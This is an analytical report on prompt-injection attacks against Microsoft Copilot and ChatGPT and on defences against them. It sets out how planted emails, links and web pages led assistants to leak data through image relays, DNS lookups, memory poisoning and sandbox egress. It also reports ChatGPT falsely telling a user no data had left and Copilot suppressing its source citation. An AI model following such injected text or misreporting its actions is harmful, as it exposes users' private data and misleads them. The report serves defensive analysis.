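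The attack started with an email from outside the company, which the employee never had to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search step could pick up the email along with the company's own documents. To improve the odds, the researchers wrote one long email that touched on many subjects employees ask about. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes four protections that then failed:

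- A classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, screened incoming text. The researchers wrote their instructions as if for the employee, and the classifier did not flag them.
- Copilot deleted outside links and images from its answers, but the code that did this missed some of the formats in which a model can write them.
- The employee's browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites. One of these belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, and would fetch any address on request. The browser contacted Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.
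- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The planted text stopped it from naming the email.

Before Teams, the researchers found another relay, a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product. It would also fetch outside addresses, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They kept looking until they found a route that required no action from the victim.

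Only the classifier was a probabilistic defence. The link filter and the image list were ordinary code, a kind of defence Microsoft calls deterministic, which guarantees something only if it covers every case. The filter missed some formats, and the list restricted which servers the browser could contact but not which servers those could contact in turn.

Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, neither administrators' settings nor users' behaviour could have prevented the attack. Microsoft confirmed to the team that the attack had affected no customers, and the company fixed the flaw on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported.

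### Three attacks that began with a link

Varonis, a data-security company, reported the next three cases, each of which needed one click from the victim. *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal. Like many AI products, Copilot accepted questions written into the address of a web link, so clicking the link opened the assistant and submitted the question. An attacker could put instructions in a genuine Microsoft link, and Copilot would run them in the signed-in session of anyone who clicked it.

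The attack had Copilot fetch a web page whose address contained the stolen data. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from the address, but it applied only to the first request, so the researchers got the data out by having Copilot make the same request again. Varonis thinks Microsoft probably limited the check to keep the product fast. The attacker's server could also reply with further instructions, so the original link didn't show what the attack would steal. The theft continued after the victim closed the tab.

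Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. According to CyberMaterial, Microsoft credited the finders and said it was continuing to strengthen its layers of protection. Varonis said that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

Five months later, Varonis published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began in the same way. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) says the researchers were surprised that Copilot's enterprise search also treated text in a link as instructions, because the business product is supposed to have additional protections. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image.

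Microsoft's software converted dangerous images in answers into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the safeguard ran. The list of approved image sites included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a function that fetches a picture from any address to analyse it. Bing therefore passed the data on, as Teams had in EchoLeak. In the demonstration, the researchers took the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code that is still valid.

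SearchLeak received the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. Microsoft rated it critical, but its severity score was only 6.5, which The Next Web attributes to the click the attack required. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another vulnerability in Copilot Personal. In the Reprompt report, a question in a link ran immediately. In the CoSnitch report, the question appeared in the text box and the user normally had to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link skipped this step. Microsoft may have added the Enter step when it fixed Reprompt, in which case it added a sensible protection but left a way around it. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a question could not run automatically. Its answers named the setting and the measures that were supposed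 to have disabled it.

Data again left through Copilot's web fetching. The attack could reach whatever the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and in one test Copilot retrieved a password from the body of an email. Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions stayed until the user deleted them by hand, even after a password change. Closing every outbound channel would not have fixed this memory flaw.

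TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the flaws, together designated CVE-2026-24301, scored 8.8. SearchLeak scored 6.5, although it exposed company data and both attacks needed one click. The higher score probably reflects the attacker's ability to alter Copilot's memory as well as read data. The difference shows that such scores are a poor guide to the danger for a particular customer.

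Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. But it told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft didn't repair it until 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Microsoft was still working on a fix for Reprompt when Varonis reported CoSnitch. So from August 2025 to August 2026, Microsoft always knew of at least one unrepaired way to steal data from Copilot Personal with a single click. Both flaws let data out by the same route.

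### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak went back to Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click attacks, which it calls ReLeak. The researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious emails. As in EchoLeak, Copilot picked up an email in the course of an ordinary request and followed the instructions in it, and Microsoft's classifier failed to stop this. Infosecurity Magazine describes three separate ways out:

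- Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server (CVE-2026-124115).
- Copilot created a document that contained such an address, and Microsoft's background software visited the address while processing the file (CVE-2026-124132). This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- Copilot ran code in its sandbox that sent the data straight to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501).

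Any one of these routes was enough for a theft. The document route could work even after the user had finished the conversation, and the sandbox route contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, as the Italian news site Punto Informatico reported.

Cato told Microsoft about the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The sandbox flaw scored 8.6, and the public records for the other two were still empty when Infosecurity Magazine reported on the flaws. Cato knew of no affected customers but concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

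### ChatGPT's sandbox compared with Copilot's

OpenAI had a similar problem earlier in the year. ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox that OpenAI said could not make outgoing network requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirms that direct attempts to reach outside servers failed, but the sandbox could still look up domain names.

A computer looks up a site's name to get its numerical address. If the nearest directory server doesn't have the address, it sends the query on to the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and read the queries it receives. Code in the sandbox could therefore put pieces of a user's data into the names it looked up, and the internet's ordinary directory system delivered them to the attacker. Replies came back by the same path, so the researchers could also send commands into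 the sandbox.

Unlike a zero-click attack, this one required the victim to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps from a web page of productivity tips, or open a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. When a test user uploaded laboratory results, the patient's name and the medical assessment reached the researchers' server. The user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, and ChatGPT said it had not.

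Before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user the data and its destination and asks for approval. It did not ask in this case, because neither the model nor the software around it treated a name lookup as sending data. Even careful users therefore had no chance to block the transfer.

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and the company finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. This is modest evidence that a provider can find such flaws without outside help, but Check Point could still exploit the flaw when it looked, and it is unclear how long OpenAI had known about the problem.

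Microsoft had described Copilot's sandbox as cut off from the internet when it wasn't, as OpenAI had with ChatGPT's. The exact gaps probably differed, since Cato's code reached an outside server directly. Copilot's flaw was also more dangerous for a company, because an email was enough to start the attack. Check Point had published its findings on 30 March, four months before Cato's first report to Microsoft, so Microsoft had a recent and well-publicised reason to test its own sandbox for leaks. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* describes another Copilot sandbox flaw, which the company Rubrik reported in February and Microsoft fixed in April. In that case, the sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did.

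Network isolation of this kind is an old problem with well-understood solutions, which don't depend on whether a model can recognise an injected instruction. A provider can run hostile code in its own sandbox, try every sort of traffic and check what gets out. These cases support Lai and Spring's argument that much of an assistant is conventional software, which the provider can secure for everyone by conventional means. They also show that two of the largest providers had not finished securing theirs.

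### Who could find and repair each flaw

None of those who found the flaws below reports that any was used in a real attack. The last two columns are judgements based on how each attack worked.

| Flaw and product | Way in | Way out | Victim's part | Score | Reported; repaired | Who could have found it | Who could have repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, relayed by Teams | No click | 9.3 | Jan 2025; by 11 June 2025 | Microsoft, or a customer with specialist attackers | Microsoft |
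| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Link | Web fetching | One click | — | Aug 2025; Jan 2026 | Microsoft, or any skilled user | Microsoft |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Image, relayed by Bing | One click | 6.5 | —; June 2026 | Microsoft, or a customer with specialist attackers | Microsoft |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Link; web page for the memory flaw | Web fetching | One click | 8.8 | Dec 2025; 18 Aug 2026 | Microsoft, or any skilled and patient user | Microsoft |
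| ReLeak (images), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image, relayed by Bing | No click | — | July–Aug 2026; 15 Nov 2026 | Microsoft, or a customer with specialist attackers | Microsoft |
| ReLeak (documents), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Microsoft's processing of saved files | No click | — | July–Aug 2026; 11 Nov 2026 | Microsoft most easily, since its own servers made the request | Microsoft |
| ReLeak (sandbox), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Direct connection from the sandbox | No click | 8.6 | July–Aug 2026; 17 Sept 2026 | Microsoft, or a customer able to test the sandbox | Microsoft |
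| Domain-name flaw, ChatGPT | Pasted prompt or custom GPT | Domain-name lookups | Pasting the prompt or opening the GPT | — | —; 20 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, which did, or any skilled user | OpenAI |

Outsiders found or reproduced every one of these flaws without access to the provider's code, so a customer could in principle have done the same. But the researchers do this work for a living, and the firm of 500 probably employs nobody who could. As the column on repair shows, only the provider fixed any of the flaws.

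### Whether the repairs removed the causes

CISA judges a manufacturer by whether a class of flaws goes away, and by that measure Microsoft's record is poor. In January 2025, an outside email could carry instructions that Microsoft 365 Copilot would follow, and it still could in the summer of 2026. This is the less damaging part of the record, however, because nobody has a complete remedy for prompt injection, and the NCSC's account of language models suggests that any provider would have the same problem.

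Microsoft has much less excuse for leaving open the routes by which data leaves Copilot, because it controls them with ordinary code. EchoLeak showed in 2025 that an attacker can get around the list of approved sites if a site on it will fetch other addresses on request. The list that Ravia published that year already included Bing, which SearchLeak used as its relay a year later. Taler then advised security teams to treat any approved site that fetches addresses for others as a possible outbound channel, and within weeks Cato reported another attack through Bing. The two Bing attacks may have used different functions, and Microsoft may have properly closed the one in SearchLeak. But the underlying mistake was the same in all three cases, and Microsoft could have looked for every instance of it after the first.

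Microsoft's own records support this. It classed SearchLeak as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command, the family of errors that includes command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists the same classification for a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Microsoft published in March 2026. Security.NL's *Microsoft dicht kritieke Copilot-lekken die datadiefstal mogelijk maken* describes three more in May that Microsoft explained in similar terms, and Security.NL's *Kritieke lekken in Exchange Online en Copilot maakten datadiefstal mogelijk* adds two in June besides SearchLeak. That makes seven flaws of one broad kind in about three months. But any sentence can act as a command to a language model, so the category is very broad and the seven may have had quite different immediate causes.

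A fair criticism of Microsoft is that it repaired an attack in one place and was slow to look for the same weakness elsewhere. The clearest example is the link attack in the consumer product in January, which was followed by one in the business product in June. The Next Web went too far in writing that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each bypassed protections that the previous repair was supposed to establish. Reprompt was in a different product from EchoLeak and began with a link, so it did not have to pass anything that Microsoft had built against EchoLeak's emails.

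There are also signs of improvement. No later report describes an earlier attack that worked again unchanged. Cato acknowledges that Copilot's defences have evolved, and it used AI agents to search for ways past them. This may mean that working attacks have become harder to find, or only that searching has become easier. Microsoft also repaired ReLeak faster, in 28 to 109 days depending on which flaw Cato reported on which date, compared with about five months for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and Microsoft may have given ReLeak higher priority because it affected the business product.

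### What a customer could have done

Suppose the firm of 500 had hired testers in January 2025 and they had discovered EchoLeak. The firm could have reported it and waited for Microsoft to fix it, or stopped using Copilot with its mail. It could not have corrected the link filter or removed Teams from the list of approved sites. It would have received Microsoft's fix on the same day as customers who had tested nothing.

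This strongly supports making the provider responsible, but a hosted service removes only the delay between the release of a repair and its installation by customers. The provider still has to produce the repair, which for these products often took several months. During that time every customer was exposed and had no way to know.

A more ordinary test would probably have given the firm false confidence, because the researchers' first attempts mostly failed. Copilot removed the plain outside links that Aim's team tried, Copilot's safeguard stopped Varonis' first attempt to send out data in the Reprompt attack, and ChatGPT's sandbox blocked Check Point's direct connections. A tester with one day and a list of known attacks might have stopped there and recorded a pass.

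The record also counts against trusting what a provider states about its product. An administrator who decided which files to connect after reading that Copilot's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic relied on a false claim. ChatGPT users who assumed that no data could leave without their approval were also wrong. Supporters of per-deployment verification are right that a default can look sound, and be documented as sound, and still let data out.

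Customers could limit the damage. In the Copilot attacks, the thief could reach at most what the signed-in victim could reach, so employees with access to far fewer folders exposed far less. Varonis recommends reviewing which services people have connected to Copilot and removing those they don't need. That work is worth doing in any deployment, although it would not have stopped any of the eight attacks. It requires no skill in attacking assistants and no knowledge of which flaw comes next.

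Monitoring gives customers limited protection against these attacks. Varonis points out that the request that carried data out in CoSnitch looked like any other page request from Copilot. In several of these attacks, the final request came from the provider's servers, which a customer's tools cannot monitor. A customer might notice an odd search of the mailbox if the provider supplies detailed logs and somebody reads them.

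### Microsoft's account and the limits of the record

Microsoft's position on these flaws has been fairly consistent. According to Security.NL, it said in June 2026 that it had published the Copilot flaws for transparency, that it had already fixed them, that nobody had misused them and that customers didn't need to do anything. It gave no further technical details. The January notices, covered in Security.NL's *Kritieke lekken in Microsoft Copilot konden aanvaller informatie laten stelen*, were just as brief. They concerned two flaws reported by outside researchers, one in Word's Copilot (scored 7.4) and one in Microsoft 365 Copilot (scored 9.3).

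Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these notices, because a company that runs its own servers could repair a flaw without telling customers. CISA's warning against counting published flaws applies here, so the eight rows of the table cannot show that ChatGPT is safer than Copilot. But Microsoft's one-sentence notices don't let outsiders judge whether a flaw is new or the return of an old one, which is what a customer would most need to know to trust the repairs.

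Cato, Varonis, Check Point and Rubrik all sell security products, and Ravia ends the EchoLeak report by offering Aim's protective software as the solution. These commercial interests give little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed and fixed them, but more reason to be cautious about words such as "weaponized" and about the proposed remedies. Some of the evidence comes from people with no product to sell. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recounts how an individual researcher disclosed another set of flaws in both Copilot products to Microsoft in 2025, including one that let data out through a preview of web content.

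Researchers publish the attacks that succeed. If Varonis spent a month attacking a Copilot feature and failed, the public record would not show it. So nobody can calculate from these cases what share of attacks succeed, or whether that share is falling. More people are also looking for vulnerabilities than in early 2025, and with better tools, so the number of discoveries could rise even while the product becomes more secure.

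Meanwhile, the products have gained new functions. Copilot now has a memory and can run code and produce finished documents. Four of the Copilot flaws described above involved these functions. Cato observed that as Copilot gains more ways to act, the familiar weakness "gains more ways out". New functions that bring new outbound channels can cancel the benefit to customers of repairs to the old ones, even though a steady number of flaws in a product that does twice as much could count as a kind of progress.

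The most important gap in the record is about harm, since it contains many severe flaws but no known victims. Microsoft can search its own logs, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is good evidence, though outsiders can't verify it. The lack of reports from customers is much weaker evidence, because most of them could have seen little of an attack. Official records add only a little. CISA's entry for the March flaw lists "Exploitation: none", but the agency made that assessment three days after the flaw became public.

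Copilot was arguably secure by default throughout, in CISA's sense, since a technique that only researchers have used is hardly "prevalent". But website owners could have taken the same comfort in the early years of SQL injection, long before those attacks peaked. Companies are now connecting assistants to their mail and files, and anyone can learn from the published attacks how they worked.

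## Whether models can be trained to resist injected instructions

EchoLeak and ReLeak both worked because Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email. If providers could train a model to ignore such instructions, gaps in image lists and sandboxes would matter much less. The NCSC doubts that anyone can fully achieve this with current models. But partial resistance can still be a useful default, and since 2025 the leading developers have made their models much harder to manipulate.

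### Defences in and around the model

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The provider's rules come first, then those of the company that built the application, then the user's request. Text in an email, web page or tool result should not count as an instruction. Developers give the model many training examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

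The ranking is only a learned habit, and the model has to infer from the text who wrote what. An email that imitates the provider's rules may therefore gain some of their authority. Ranking also can't help if the surrounding software misidentifies the source of an instruction. In the Reprompt and SearchLeak attacks, the attacker's words reached Copilot as though the user had typed them, so even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have given them the user's authority.

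Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to try to make its source clearer, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Another technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to help the model follow it. But the model receives the markers and the repeated request as more text in the same sequence, and nothing forces it to act on them.

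Developers can add a classifier, like the one that failed to stop EchoLeak, to screen incoming text or the finished answer without retraining the main model. But a classifier is also trained on examples, and many injections look like ordinary office mail. A message saying that company policy requires staff to record a change in a certain way may be genuine or planted, and a classifier without access to the firm's policies can't distinguish the two. If developers make the classifier stricter, it blocks more genuine mail.

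Even when a filter correctly detects an attack, it can keep the assistant from completing the user's task, because discarding a whole email also discards the facts the user wanted. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a classifier of this kind. It blocked nearly all of one type of attack, but the assistant it protected completed the user's task only about 16% of the time.

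### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of old attacks, which makes it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to get past each defence. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

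Each attack was a loop of proposing wordings, scoring how close each came to success, and revising the best ones. In some tests a language model revised the wordings, in others the researchers trained a model to write better attacks, and in others people wrote the attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the ten injection defences. A dash means that the paper's text gives no separate figure. The original evaluations of most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero.

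| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | — | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | — | Above 90% |
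| PIGuard | Classifier | — | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test task | Near zero | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | — | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In the automated searches, a task was counted as broken if the search eventually found wording that worked, so a rate of 95% does not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would succeed.

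In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of tasks where the researchers compared the two, the human group succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. But most individual submissions failed. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it.

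The researchers also gave their attackers a lot of help. The search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, and the team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. A stranger who emails the firm of 500 gets no such feedback. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't show how much effort that takes, which matters for a default that only has to resist common techniques. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

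### Training against attacks that keep changing

The same paper describes an approach that has worked better in image recognition, where developers generated new attacks against models throughout training. This gave the models real resistance, while training against a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection.

OpenAI now does something similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train the models it sells. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model, covers OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden in outside content. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 0.21% for Astra.

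That is about an eighteenfold improvement, but GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for the test, so the figure may partly measure how well Astra learned to resist one attacker. When Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried attacks from its public competitions, Astra failed in 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The two measures differ, but this roughly threefold improvement is probably a better guide to how Astra would do against unfamiliar attackers.

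A study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology gives a reason for this caution. Help Net Security reports that they retrained two versions of a small model, one on 7,132 working attacks found by an automated tool and the other on 4,282 found by a different tool. They then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because the original model was weak on them. In the worst case, the version trained on more attacks failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The version trained on more attacks did worse in three of the study's four set-ups.

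The researchers think this is partly because a tool that finds a successful trick keeps rewording it, so the larger collection contained more copies but few new techniques. Their method rewards the tool for finding new techniques, and trains the model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After that training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that revised their wording about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

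### What developers report

In Anthropic's system cards, the results vary greatly with what the assistant is doing. The first three rows below come from its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported, and the last comes from its May card for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Task | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | 200 | 0% | — |
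| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% | — |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browsing | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The same model resisted every injected instruction in a programming test but often followed them in a test where it operated a computer through the screen. A provider that advertised only the programming result would mislead a firm whose employees want an assistant to operate their computers this way.

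Safeguards around the model made a large difference for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat says it failed in none of 129 browsing environments with safeguards on and "thinking" (the text a model generates before it answers) turned off. A customer who rents the model without the provider's safeguards may therefore get a much less secure system than this result suggests.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios. The Decoder covered the result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for other companies' models from the Opus 5 system card. Attackers succeeded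 against the best of these, Meta's Muse Spark, in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts.

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% can't be used to rank the two models, even though both figures come from Gray Swan's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies evidently used different sets of attacks or different settings.

### What outsiders found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most released in 2025. An attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, left no sign of it in its answer to the user.

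Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Across all models, attacks succeeded most often when the assistant used tools such as mail or shopping services (4.8%) and less often when it operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

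The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action to aim for. A stranger writing to the firm of 500 would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the scoring left out many harmful actions that the model mentioned in its answer, even though a user who reads the answer may be too late to stop the action.

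More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Resistance seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models, so customers can't assume that it will improve as models become more capable.

The organisers also tested whether attacks that beat one model worked on others. None of the attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at rates from 44% to 81%. A resistant model thus gives good protection against attacks that criminals develop on weaker ones. This is close to what CISA means by resisting prevalent techniques.

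In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did much worse. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. When an integrator builds its own assistant, its choice of model can affect security far more than any change to the prompt.

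The best results still need testing by people who choose their own methods. The security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its test built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. All 720 injection attempts failed in the commissioned test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check and has been the default since mid-August 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked the same mode and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

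Rehberger built a website on which the assistant's ordinary steps led it to run his code. Training a model to rank instructions by source gives little protection against an attack like this, because there is no hostile instruction to reject.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, that is about 63%.

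Readers can check the formula against published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other figures appear above.

| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
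| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula's every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because tasks differ in difficulty. If every attack succeeds on one of 100 tasks and none succeeds on the other 99, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has still broken only one, so the rate is 1%, while the formula gives 63%. Real tasks are less extreme, but any variation in difficulty makes the formula overstate the chance of a break-in.

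Attackers who learn from their failures, however, are more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, but an adaptive attacker keeps what almost worked and revises it. Spotlighting stopped about 99% of fixed attacks but failed on more than 95% of tasks against an adaptive search. Nobody could have predicted from the 1% rate how quickly it would fail, because that rate was measured on different attacks.

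An attacker can also open an account with a widely sold assistant, privately test several hundred versions of an email, and send only the one that works. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. So although 99.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 failed, a victim who received one of the successful ones would have had roughly an even chance of losing data, if the circumstances matched those in the competition.

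The circumstances often won't match, since the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask or which connectors the firm has switched on. This makes attacks harder, but not impossible, to reuse. One participant in the competition wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### A default used by millions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been fairly candid about the limits of training. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. Anthropic has described an adaptive attacker succeeding 1% of the time as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS. Both companies took these positions before their latest results, but a lower attack success rate doesn't change the reasoning. OpenAI calls Astra its most resistant model so far but does not claim it is immune.

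Low attack success rates support part of the case for provider responsibility, because only the provider can train a hosted model. A fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on a demanding test probably means that many careless or copied attacks now fail. That may be enough protection for an assistant that only summarises mail.

The same success rate carries a different risk when many people use one model, because the failures tend to happen together. To use invented figures, suppose an assistant has ten million users and each receives one planted email a month. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 20,000 of the emails would work, and if the failures were independent, the total would stay close to that every month. With a shared model, most months might pass with very few thefts, until somebody finds wording that works half the time and sends it to every user, causing about five million thefts.

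The provider could then train the model against the new attack, or block it, and protect all ten million users at once. But it would first have to learn that the attack exists, and thousands of the successful attacks in the competition left no sign in the user's answer. Training can therefore make thefts rarer, but it can't set an upper limit on how many users a new attack will reach. If an assistant must never send the firm's price list to a stranger, something other than the model has to prevent it.

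## Whether software around the model can guarantee security

Some designers assume that an attacker will sooner or later deceive the model, so they build the rest of the assistant to ensure the deception can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software outside the model enforces this limit, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the text.

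### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL is a leading design of this kind. Suppose the purchasing employee asks the assistant to find the supplier's latest email about deliveries and send the dates to the warehouse manager. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model, which can plan tool calls, reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the dates and sends them to the warehouse manager. The plan is now fixed, before any outsider's text has come in.
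2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under a name. The privileged model can refer to that name but never receives the email's text.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the dates in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the dates carry the label of the supplier's email.
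5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy lets the warehouse manager, a colleague, see what a supplier wrote about deliveries, so the message goes out.

A hidden instruction in the email might tell the quarantined model to send the price list to an outside address. The model may follow it, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that opens the price list. The instruction can only corrupt the answer, for example by replacing the true delivery date with a false one, which the warehouse manager would then receive. CaMeL's developers left protection against misleading text out of their goals, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

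The labels matter more when the plan sends something to an outsider. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who asks the assistant to answer an email by finding the information its sender requested in the user's recent mail. A planted instruction could make the assistant hide extra information in the reply, even in invisible characters. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the plan has to include that reply. A label check can prevent it, because the reply draws on private mail that the recipient isn't allowed to read. But a reply with nothing hidden in it carries the same labels, so the check blocks that too unless the user approves it.

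### What the design patterns give up

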